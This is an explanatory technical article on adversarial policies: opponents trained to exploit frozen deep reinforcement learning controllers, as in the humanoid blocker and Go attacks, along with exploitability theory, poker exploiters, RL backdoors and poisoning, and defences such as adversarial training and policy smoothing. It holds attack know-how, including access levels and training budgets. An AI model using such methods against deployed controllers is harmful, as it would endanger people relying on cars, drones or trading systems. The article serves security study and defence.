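# Security of deep reinforcement learning policies deployed among hostile agents

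## Learned controllers and the opponents that can exploit them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a robot, a car or a player in a game. These controllers can do very well against the opponents they met in training and still lose to one that behaves oddly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set two simulated humanoid robots against each other, a runner trying to cross a line and a blocker trying to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the rounds. A blocker that lay contorted on the ground and never stood up won 86%, because the runner fell over without the blocker touching it.

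The runner here is the *victim*, the policy under attack. The *attacker* is the person or organisation that wants it to fail and controls at least one other agent in its environment. The blocker's strange routine is an *adversarial policy*, meaning one that someone has trained or designed to make a particular victim fail, using only the actions open to an ordinary participant. Nobody broke the rules of the game or tampered with the runner's software. This is a problem for anyone who deploys a learned controller among strangers, because ordinary computer security works by keeping intruders out, and this opponent is allowed to be there.

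### From training to deployment

Reinforcement learning finds a rule of behaviour without anyone having to write the rule down. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. The agent's rule is its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

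$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which can work from camera images or dozens of joint readings, where a table listing every state would be far too large. Some training methods run the current network for a while, estimate which actions brought more reward than expected, and adjust the weights to make those actions more likely. Others train the network to predict the return from each action, then pick the action with the highest prediction. In both cases, the network learns to respond to other agents from the situations that arise in training, so its responses depend a good deal on which agents it trained with.

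Learned controllers are very often trained by *self-play*, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as practice against copies or past versions of the agent itself. The opponent improves as the learner does, and nobody has to supply expert games. Self-play has produced programs that surpass human experts at Go and chess, but the learner only practises against versions of itself. The runner had trained this way, and no version of its opponent had tried to win from the floor.

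According to Gleave and colleagues, the standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce untested faults. A *frozen policy* is one whose weights do not change after deployment. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, takes a similar approach, listing verification and validation, robustness testing and configuration control among the parts of AI assurance and warning that systems may be sensitive to model updates. In June 2026 it released for comment a draft of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning. Configuration control is less strict than freezing because it allows tested updates. How closely real deployments follow the practice of freezing affects attackers' opportunities, and establishing this requires separate evidence.

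Validation of this kind mostly guards against accidents. In "The Faults in Our π*s", Behzadan and Munir (2018) distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns an agent learning to violate a stated criterion such as "avoid collisions", while security concerns someone trying to make the agent fail. They point out that a driving policy proven safe can still end up in a collision if an attacker interferes with its sensors. The proof applies only under the conditions it assumes, so an attacker looks for conditions it doesn't cover.

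### The game, and how freezing simplifies it

With two agents in the same environment, the Markov decision process becomes a *Markov game*. Gleave and colleagues write it as

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

with $\alpha$ for the attacker's agent and $\nu$ for the victim. There is one set of states but two sets of actions. The transition function $T : S \times A_\alpha \times A_\nu \to \Delta(S)$ takes the current state and both agents' actions and returns a probability distribution over next states. Each player also has a reward function of its own, $R_\alpha$ or $R_\nu$, which turns the present state $s$, the two actions and the next state $s'$ into a number. For the two robots, the state holds the positions and velocities of both bodies, $T$ is the physics simulator, and the rewards depend on whether the runner reaches the line. If one side's gain always equals the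 other's loss, as here, the game is *zero-sum*. Where both can gain or both can lose, as in traffic, it is *general-sum*.

A game like this is hard to learn in because each player's best policy depends on the other's, and the other may be learning too. Freezing the victim removes that difficulty for the attacker. In any state $s$ the victim now draws its action $a_\nu$ from the fixed distribution $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and nothing the attacker does will alter that distribution. From the attacker's side, the victim's choice is one more source of chance in the environment, like friction or wind. The attacker can therefore fold it into the dynamics:

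$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

Written out as probabilities, with a sum over everything the victim might do, the new transition function is

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

Suppose that in a certain state the runner steps forward with probability 0.8 and turns with probability 0.2. Given what the blocker is doing, stepping leads to a fall with probability 0.1 and turning leads to a fall with probability 0.6. The attacker can then treat the fall as a random event with a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), without representing the runner's action separately. Rewards that depend only on who won don't even require this averaging, because the victim's action isn't in the reward formula.

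The remaining problem, $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$, is a single-agent Markov decision process, which the attacker can solve with an off-the-shelf learning algorithm and a reward for making the victim lose. The attacker usually cannot know $T_\alpha$, since it contains the victim's unknown policy, but reinforcement learning only requires samples, which the attacker gets by playing. The attacker cannot change $\pi_\nu$ either, but it can use its own actions to keep steering the victim into states where $\pi_\nu$ selects bad actions.

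The reduction depends on the victim's policy staying fixed. If the deployer retrains the policy in response, $T_\alpha$ changes and the attacker's solution may become outdated. A program that searches ahead before each move still counts as fixed, provided that its search procedure does not change. Some victims, including several of the simulated robots, carry memory from one step to the next. That memory has to count as part of the state, even though the attacker cannot observe it. The reduction does not show how much the attacker can gain, which depends on the victim's *exploitability*, or how much more a best-responding opponent gains against it than against optimal play.

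Adversarial attacks do not require a two-player game. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) hold every agent fixed except the attacker's, so the others become part of the environment's dynamics. Their attacker controls neutral bystanders that take no part in the victim's task and influence the victim only through the shared surroundings. In zero-sum games, the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, but in traffic the victim's reward is often private. Peng and colleagues therefore build a substitute from two visible signs of failure, damage to the victim and delay to its task.

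### Attacks of a different kind

Surveys tend to classify attacks on deep reinforcement learning by their target. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An adversarial policy does not fit neatly into this list, because it alters the environment only as any participant does by being present.

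*Observation perturbation* is the attack most often confused with exploitation by an opponent. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took networks trained to play Atari games and altered the screen image before it reached the network. They changed each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, in the direction that most reduced the network's preference for its chosen action. The game itself was unchanged, so in Pong the paddle missed a ball that was still in its original position. In many cases, a change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by at least half. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in the ordinary 8-bit format.

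The formal model of this attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). The attacker replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\hat{s}$, from a permitted set of nearby states. The victim acts on $\hat{s}$, while the environment continues from $s$. An adversarial policy instead changes $s$ itself by acting, and the victim's sensors report the result correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, show that a frozen victim also simplifies this attacker's problem into a decision process, whose "actions" are the false states, so the mathematics is nearly the same for both kinds of attacker. For the defender, training against a fixed opponent is still an ordinary Markov decision process,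 but training against a fixed perturber is a harder, partially observed problem because the victim never gets the true state.

For a deployer, the larger difference is the access an attacker needs. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, argues that attackers can rarely access a victim's sensory input directly. Another driver, for example, can affect what a car's camera records but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival's data feed but cannot edit anyone else's orders. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, make the same argument against a study by Lan and colleagues, who made a Go program play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues observe that an attacker able to force moves on an opponent could simply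 make it resign.

The terminology is inconsistent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "adversarial policies" for networks that add noise to the victim's observations or apply disturbance forces to the physics. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) classifies the robot experiment as an attack that perturbs observations. A claim that a controller is robust to adversarial policies may therefore cover only sensor noise, so a buyer should ask which attacks it covers.

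*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the rewards, the actions or the environment's behaviour so that the victim learns the wrong policy. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a car whose training reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. Someone who spoofs the GPS signal teaches the car to navigate wrongly. A backdoor is a more targeted version. The attack in *SleeperNets* (2024) alters rewards so that the trained agent performs its task nearly optimally until a trigger pattern appears, then takes an action the attacker chose. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, plant backdoors through a flawed software component, or in the network after training. All of these attacks require tampering with the victim or its supply chain, whereas an adversarial policy can work against a victim that its owner trained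 honestly and stored securely.

### Exploitation or skill

An opponent that beats a learned policy may simply be the better player. If someone found a more efficient way to train a Go program and beat the current champion with it, that might be an important result, but Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack. Win rate alone cannot distinguish better play from a trick, since both produce wins.

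*Non-transitivity*, the pattern found in rock-paper-scissors, distinguishes opponents that exploit a particular victim from opponents that are more skilled. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so all players can be ranked in a single order. Skill is roughly transitive, so an opponent that wins through skill should also beat the players its victim beats. If it loses to them, its success must come from something particular to the victim. The Go attack fits this pattern, since its adversarial policy beats KataGo, a program stronger than human professionals, but loses to human amateurs.

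Wang and colleagues also track how much computation the attack uses in training and in play, so that merely training KataGo for longer than the victim or letting it search deeper does not count as an attack. A cycle is good evidence of exploitation, but its absence does not rule exploitation out, because a strong player may also know a trick that works against the victim. The cycle test also requires a definition of winning, which may not exist on a public road. There, one has to compare how the victim performs among ordinary drivers with how it performs next to the suspect driver, and ask whether the suspect is doing anything that would trouble a competent driver.

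### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in how closely they can inspect the victim, and the literature distinguishes three levels of access.

With *white-box* access, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate how each input affects the output. The basic form of the pixel attack on Atari games relies on this. With *gray-box* access, the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot see the weights. Wang and colleagues used gray-box access against KataGo. When planning its own moves, their program ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. An attacker has this access whenever they can run a copy of the victim, as anyone can with a commercial or open-source Go program.

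*Black-box* access means that the attacker sees only the victim's behaviour. The robot attack needed no more than this, but it assumed an unlimited supply, and its 20 million time steps of practice are far more than a stranger would get from meeting the same car on a motorway. Usage of the term also varies. Huang and colleagues call their attacker black-box even when it knows the victim's training algorithm and network architecture and lacks only the random starting weights. That attacker trains its own policy, computes the perturbation on it, and relies on *transfer*, the tendency of an attack on one victim to work on another. The levels of access also overlap, because an attacker who has recorded enough of the victim's behaviour can train a replica and has white-box access to that replica.

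### Where the question arises

A game-playing program open to the public faces strangers, and some of them will look for tricks to beat it. A trading policy acts on market data that includes its competitors' orders, so a competitor can place orders with the policy's reaction in mind. An automated car has to respond to drivers and pedestrians it knows nothing about, and Peng and colleagues imagine a company causing crashes among a rival's cars for commercial advantage. In contested airspace, a learned policy flying a drone would face aircraft whose operators openly want it to fail. Industrial control is the least obvious case. *RoAd-RL* (2026) lists industrial automation among the fields where the use of learned agents is growing, but an adversarial policy can exploit a controller there only if an outsider's ordinary actions reach it, as a large customer's demand for electricity reaches a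 grid controller.

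## Theory: why strong policies can still be exploited

How much an attacker can gain against a frozen victim depends on the victim's exploitability, which has an exact definition in a zero-sum game. Let $v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's expected return when it plays $\pi_\nu$ and its opponent plays $\pi_\alpha$. The *value* of the game, $v^*$, is the most the victim could guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent:

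$$v^* = \max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

The opponent policy that costs a particular victim most is the *best response* to it. Exploitability is the gap between the value of the game and what the victim gets against its best response:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = v^* - \min_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, $v^* = 0$. Suppose the victim plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2.

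| Opponent | Chance of beating the victim | Chance of losing to it | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Always paper | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Always scissors | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The gain of an opponent that mixes moves is a weighted average of the first three rows, so no mixture gains more than always playing paper, and the victim's exploitability is 0.3. Testing the victim for a million rounds against the uniform opponent would show an even contest and would not reveal this weakness. Always playing paper takes no skill and would lose every round to a player who always chose scissors.

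Strong programs can also be exploited in games people care about, such as poker. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, including the second- and third-placed entries in that year's main computer poker competition. In matches among the top three, the winning margin was always less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Opponents built to exploit each competition program they tested won more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, while a program that folded every hand would have lost only 750. The third-placed program was less exploitable than the second-placed one.

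Exploitability is a crude measure in games that end in a win or a loss. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a winning line. This second measure is often more useful to a deployer because it helps identify who would have the resources to attack.

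### Equilibrium, and why training misses it

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, and that the order of "max" and "min" in the definition of $v^*$ doesn't affect its value. A victim that plays its half of an equilibrium gets at least $v^*$ against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero. However, equilibrium play is defensive and doesn't take full advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, which only draws on average against someone who always plays rock.

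There are procedures that provably lead to equilibrium. In *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly works out a best response to the average of everything its opponent has done so far, and mixes that response into its own average:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{BR}}.$$

In the same year, Robinson proved that these averages converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Self-play resembles fictitious play, and Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play have the same guarantee. This gave people some reason to hope that a program trained by self-play would be hard to exploit.

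Even in theory, the guarantee is limited because convergence can be extremely slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the players' combined exploitability shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproved this for players who may break ties between equally good actions in any way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten actions and no ties after the first round where the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that for every whole number $k \ge 2$ some game has rate $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k = 8$ has 76 actions, and halving the exploitability takes about $2^8 = 256$ times as many rounds. These games are worst cases constructed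 to make convergence slow, and algorithms closely related to fictitious play do reach $t^{-1/2}$.

A more practical problem is that only the *average* policy converges. In the rock-paper-scissors run that Abernethy and colleagues trace, both players repeat one action for a long stretch, then switch to the next, and the stretches keep getting longer. Average play slowly approaches one third for each action, but at any moment the current policy is a single action, which the right opponent beats every time. A deep self-play program usually deploys its latest network, and storing and mixing hundreds of old networks is awkward.

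Plain self-play trains each version of a policy to beat the one before, without averaging over versions. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and no version is less exploitable than the last even though each beats its predecessor. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier equilibrium-finding methods usually cycle or diverge in games with continuous actions, the kind most robots and vehicles use.

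The proofs also require accurate best responses. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) states that a weakened form of fictitious play tolerates approximate best responses if their errors shrink to zero as training continues. This condition may fail in practice because developers stop each round of training when the budget runs out. The network may also be unable to represent the best response, or may overfit to recent opponents and forget how to handle older ones.

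Training can also settle in a *local* equilibrium, where the two agents appear to have converged because no small change to either one's network weights would help it, although a very different policy would. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work on such victims because their attacker starts from random weights and is likely to begin far from where the victim and its training partner settled.

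The last difficulty is that mistakes can persist in situations that training rarely produces. A learning algorithm corrects mistakes roughly in proportion to how often they reduce reward, so a mistake in a position that never comes up is not corrected. An attacker can then bring about that position. Timbers and colleagues saw this in a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go and other board games. Their attacker steered the game to a nearly full board on which the network predicted a certain win, although it was about to lose under the computer scoring rules. Their best guess is that such boards appeared only at the very start of the network's training, and that it later lost what it had learned about how they end.

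### Whether skill closes the gaps

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles die out among strong players, which would make them matter less. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The top is narrow at both ends because very bad players lose to everyone and the very best beat everyone. Players in between have a wide range of styles that beat one another in circles.

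The argument includes a proof that the middle is enormous. In Go, two players can spend the opening placing stones on their own halves of the board, and the order of the stones can encode about 1,000 bits. Each player can use these bits to announce an identity number, look up the intended winner in a table agreed beforehand, and resign if the table lists them as the loser. Any pattern of wins and losses among $2^{1000}$ such players is therefore possible, including one giant cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues place these players in the middle because nobody would play this way to win.

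The evidence for the narrowing at the top is experimental. Researchers generated about 1,000 players per game, mostly from search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They matched the players against each other and measured the size of the groups of mutually cycling players at each skill level. The games that people play showed the spinning-top shape, while some games invented by theorists did not. In a simple learning experiment on the same data, training against a small pool of opponents led to cycling, but above a critical pool size it nearly always reached the best player. This is the theoretical case for training against a varied population.

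In Go, the adversarial policy beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so the spinning-top picture does not hold for every individual player. If it did, a policy near the top would rarely lose to a weak one. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), found that more than 10,000 human games fit the spinning top, yet successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program beat one another in a cycle.

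The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Czarnecki and colleagues' simplest model requires every player in a higher layer to beat every player in a lower one, and KataGo breaks that rule. Their more realistic version only requires a stronger group, playing its best mixture, to do at least as well as a weaker group, so one strong player can still lose to a particular weak one. Their sample of players also came from search programs built to win or to lose, and is unlikely to include a player designed around one opponent's blind spot. Czarnecki and colleagues suspected that learning algorithms suffer more from non-transitivity than humans do, and cited exploits that people had found in game-playing programs. The spinning top is therefore reasonable evidence about how typical players compare as they improve, but it gives little reason to think that no weak opponent can beat a particular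 network.

### What a failed attack proves

For large games nobody can calculate exploitability directly, because finding the exact best response means working through the whole game. That is just about possible for limit hold'em, with its fixed bet sizes and roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit game has about $10^{160}$. The alternative is to train an attacker and see how well it does. Whatever policy $\pi_\alpha$ the attacker finds, it cannot do better than the best response, so

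$$v^* - v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \le \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu).$$

The measured loss is only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is, so a failed attack does not establish an upper bound. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker who tried only rock and scissors would lose with both and might wrongly report that the victim was safe.

Lisý and Bowling give an example of this. One of their victims knew its cards exactly but had been prepared for only a few bet sizes. When they restricted their attacker to those sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. When they allowed it 56 betting options in the last two rounds of each hand, it won 2,403 against the same victim. Small choices in the attacker's design also mattered. Against another program, waiting until the third round to bet raised the attacker's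 winnings from 619 to 5,062. It had been betting too early, before it could use what it would learn later in the hand.

Timbers and colleagues trained attackers with more general methods, reinforcement learning and search. They could calculate the true exploitability of a poker player that always calls, and their attacker found only 69% of it. In chess, their attacker beat an early version of their AlphaZero replica but none with twice as much training or more. They thought it failed because it never won a game against the later versions and so got no signal about which moves were good. They didn't conclude that those versions were secure.

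A failed attack is some evidence of what an attacker with similar resources would find, provided the tester reports how much effort went into it and shows that the same method succeeds against comparable victims with known weaknesses. Putting an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do requires a proof.

### Games where both sides can lose

The argument so far assumes a zero-sum game, but traffic is not zero-sum. Suppose two cars, one driven by a learned controller, reach a junction together, and each can wait or go. If one goes and the other waits, the first to cross scores 2 and the other scores 1. If both wait, each scores 0. If both go, they crash and each scores −10.

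| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Controller goes** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |

A controller that always waits is easy to exploit. A driver who knows it will wait will go every time and get a payoff of 2, whereas two cars taking turns would average 1.5 each. Yet waiting is the controller's best reply to that driver, and the pair "controller waits, other goes" is a Nash equilibrium, so the controller is exploitable even though it is driving sensibly. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for this reason, noting that in driving even the optimal policy may be exploitable.

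A controller could still be designed to maximize its worst-case expected payoff. If it goes with probability $q$, it expects $2q$ when the other car waits and $1 - 11q$ when the other car goes. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $q = 1/13$, which guarantees $2/13$, or about 0.15. Always waiting guarantees only 0, because a malicious driver can sit at the junction and refuse to move. But no sensible deployer would want the policy with the best guarantee, because it pulls out in front of a crossing car once in every thirteen meetings on average to avoid getting stuck behind a driver who won't move. A heavier penalty for crashing makes this rarer, but no finite penalty reduces the probability to zero.

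Equilibrium is also less helpful outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, each side can safely use any of its equilibrium policies, whichever one the other side uses. The junction has one equilibrium in which the controller goes first and another in which the other car does, and if each follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they crash. Fictitious play is also not guaranteed to converge in general outside zero-sum games.

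The sensible goal is therefore to limit particular harms. A deployer might require the controller to avoid every avoidable collision, however the other car behaves, but accept limited delays caused by rude drivers. The deployer must judge how much delay is acceptable for the service, since exploitability does not determine this.

### A guarantee against partial control

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, offer something closer to an upper limit. They model an attacker who only partly controls the other agent, as when someone has hijacked it and its normal software keeps taking over. Let $\hat\pi_\alpha$ be the other agent's normal policy and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ the attacker's. At each step the attacker's policy acts with probability $\epsilon$:

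$$\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives the attacker full control, as in the robot attack. An attacker may also choose to keep $\epsilon$ low, because an agent that mostly behaves normally is harder to spot than one lying on the ground. The attacker aims to reduce the victim's return, so the contest between them is zero-sum even if the original task was cooperative.

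With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Liu and colleagues prove that such an attack changes the victim's expected return by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound limits an opponent's behaviour directly, which is rare, but it is usually too large to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the victim's total return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005, meaning the attacker acts on fewer than one step in 200. The authors acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

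Liu and colleagues' defence is a form of adversarial training. The usual method updates victim and attacker at similar speeds, and their strategies can cycle without settling. Their method lets the attacker learn much faster, so that it is always close to a best response, while the victim takes small steps against it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the best-responding attacker plays paper, so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves 0.1 of the victim's probability from rock to scissors, leaving rock at 0.4 and paper and scissors at 0.3 each. Exploitability drops from 0.3 to 0.1, and smaller steps can bring it closer to zero. When Liu and colleagues ran five training methods on this game, only the one with the faster attacker reached low exploitability, close to zero.

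The theorem says that after $T$ steps the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, is within $\delta$ of the lowest that any policy could achieve. When the attacker computes an exact best response each time, the number of steps needed is

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta^2}\,\mathrm{poly}\!\left(C, |S|, |A_\alpha|, |A_\nu|, \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $|S|$, $|A_\alpha|$ and $|A_\nu|$ count the states and each side's actions, and "poly" stands for some polynomial. $C$ measures how hard the environment is to explore, and it has to be finite. Roughly, training episodes must start in a wide enough range of states to cover those that good play will reach. A second version replaces the exact best response with fast gradient steps. It needs more iterations, with learning rates proportional to $\delta^4$ for the attacker and $\delta^8$ for the victim.

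The result is global, which is unusual for this kind of problem, but it applies to policies stored as tables, with a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state. A deep network shares its weights across states, so correcting its behaviour in one state can worsen it in another, and the proof step that rules out bad local solutions is no longer guaranteed to hold. A humanoid robot's joint angles are continuous, so $|S|$ is infinite. The fast attacker would also be a network and might miss the best response, so the lower-bound problem would recur during training. The theorem also treats the other agent's normal policy and the value of $\epsilon$ as given. If the game favours the attacker, the victim may still do badly even at the lowest achievable exploitability.

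Liu and colleagues presented the tabular case as a first step and also tested the method beyond it. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, they could compute exploitability exactly, and training with a large enough difference in speed lowered it. In simulated robot sumo, attackers trained against the finished victim did worse than attackers trained against victims from ordinary self-play or fictitious play. The sumo result is encouraging, but it was measured with trained attackers and carries no guarantee.

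### Why input certificates do not cover opponents

Deep networks do have proofs of robustness, for a different threat. In *policy smoothing*, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, developed, the victim adds random Gaussian noise to each observation before acting on it. The attacker may add a perturbation $\epsilon_t$ of its own at every step $t$ and may choose it in the light of everything that has happened so far, within a total budget $B$ for the whole episode:

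$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert_2^2} \le B.$$

The noise blurs the difference between a clean observation and a slightly altered one, which limits how much the alteration can change the outcome. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for the purpose of the guarantee, the worst attacker is one that spends the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. The calculation then reduces to comparing two bell curves a distance $B$ apart. If the smoothed victim reaches some score with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, it still reaches it under attack with probability at least

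$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.9$, a budget of half of $\sigma$ leaves at least 78%, a budget equal to $\sigma$ leaves 61%, and one of three times $\sigma$ leaves only 4%. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network's structure. In Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the proven minimum for smoothed victims was higher than the score that undefended victims actually got under a practical attack.

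One reason an opponent's behaviour falls outside this guarantee is that it changes the runner's observations too much. A blocker that lies down instead of standing changes many of the joint positions the runner observes, by large amounts, at every step, and all these changes count against a single budget for the episode. Covering them would take so much noise that the runner could hardly tell where its opponent was.

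The second reason, which holds even if the changes are small, is that a new opponent policy changes the environment itself, for instance by blocking a path or tripping the victim. Kumar and colleagues treat the environment and the victim as one system, and the attacker as another that can only add numbers to the victim's observations. When the opponent's policy changes instead, there is no false observation for the certificate to limit, and the probability $p$, which was measured in an environment with the old opponents, no longer applies.

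## Experiments with simulated robots

The blocker that wins while lying on the ground comes from a set of four games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use. Gleave and colleagues took their victims from Bansal and colleagues, who had designed the games in 2018 and published the trained players. Those players had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each player senses the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

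In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The attacker had black-box access and used proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy through small, limited updates. It received a reward only at the end of each round, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures exclude the search for good training settings, in which Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations on two of the games. They published the settings, so anyone repeating the attack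 can skip the search.

### Where the attack worked

The attacker did best in games where it could fall over without penalty. This is how the blocker won 86% of its games in You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend, the attacking goalkeeper also never stood up, and it did better than normal goalkeepers against most kickers.

In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of rounds while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of rounds against the other two, and the best normal opponent did better against both. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants.

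The 86% comes from the best of five training runs, and a typical run does much worse. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo et al., 2021) reports an average only slightly above 50% over eight repeats of the attack on the runner, hardly better than the normal blocker's 47%. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu et al., 2021), the strongest blocker from six runs won 84%. An attacker can train several blockers and use only the best one, and five runs in a row would take less than two days on the same hardware. Because results vary so much between runs, someone testing a controller can learn little from a single failed run.

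### Why the victims fail

An attacker on the ground might win by getting in the runner's way. To check this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its readings of the opponent's joints with constant values typical of the start of a round. Against the same attacker, the blinded runner won 99% of rounds, while the sighted one had won 14%. The attacker evidently wasn't obstructing the runner physically, so its advantage must have come through what the runner saw.

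Blinding the runner to its opponent helped it against the attacker, which is surprising because an ideal decision-maker facing a fixed opponent could never do worse by seeing more, since it could ignore the extra information. The runner had learned to rely on its view of the opponent, and the attacker exploited that reliance. Blinding the runner is not a remedy, because a normal blocker's win rate rose to 78% when the runner was blind. The test also covers only an attacker trained against the sighted runner. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner to resist this attacker, a new one learned to trip it up.

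Guo and colleagues repeated the blinding test with Gleave and colleagues' method of attack. The explanation held in only two of the four games.

| Game | Attacker's wins when the victim can see | Attacker's wins when the victim is blind |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 55% | 3% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 3% |
| Sumo Humans | 35% | 32% |
| Sumo Ants | 9% | 5% |

In Sumo Humans, blinding the victim hardly changed how often the attacker won, while the victim won less often and more rounds ended in draws. The kneeling attacker may simply be hard to push over. Gleave and colleagues' finding that an attacker can confuse a victim through its observations therefore applies mainly to the games where the attacker lies on the floor.

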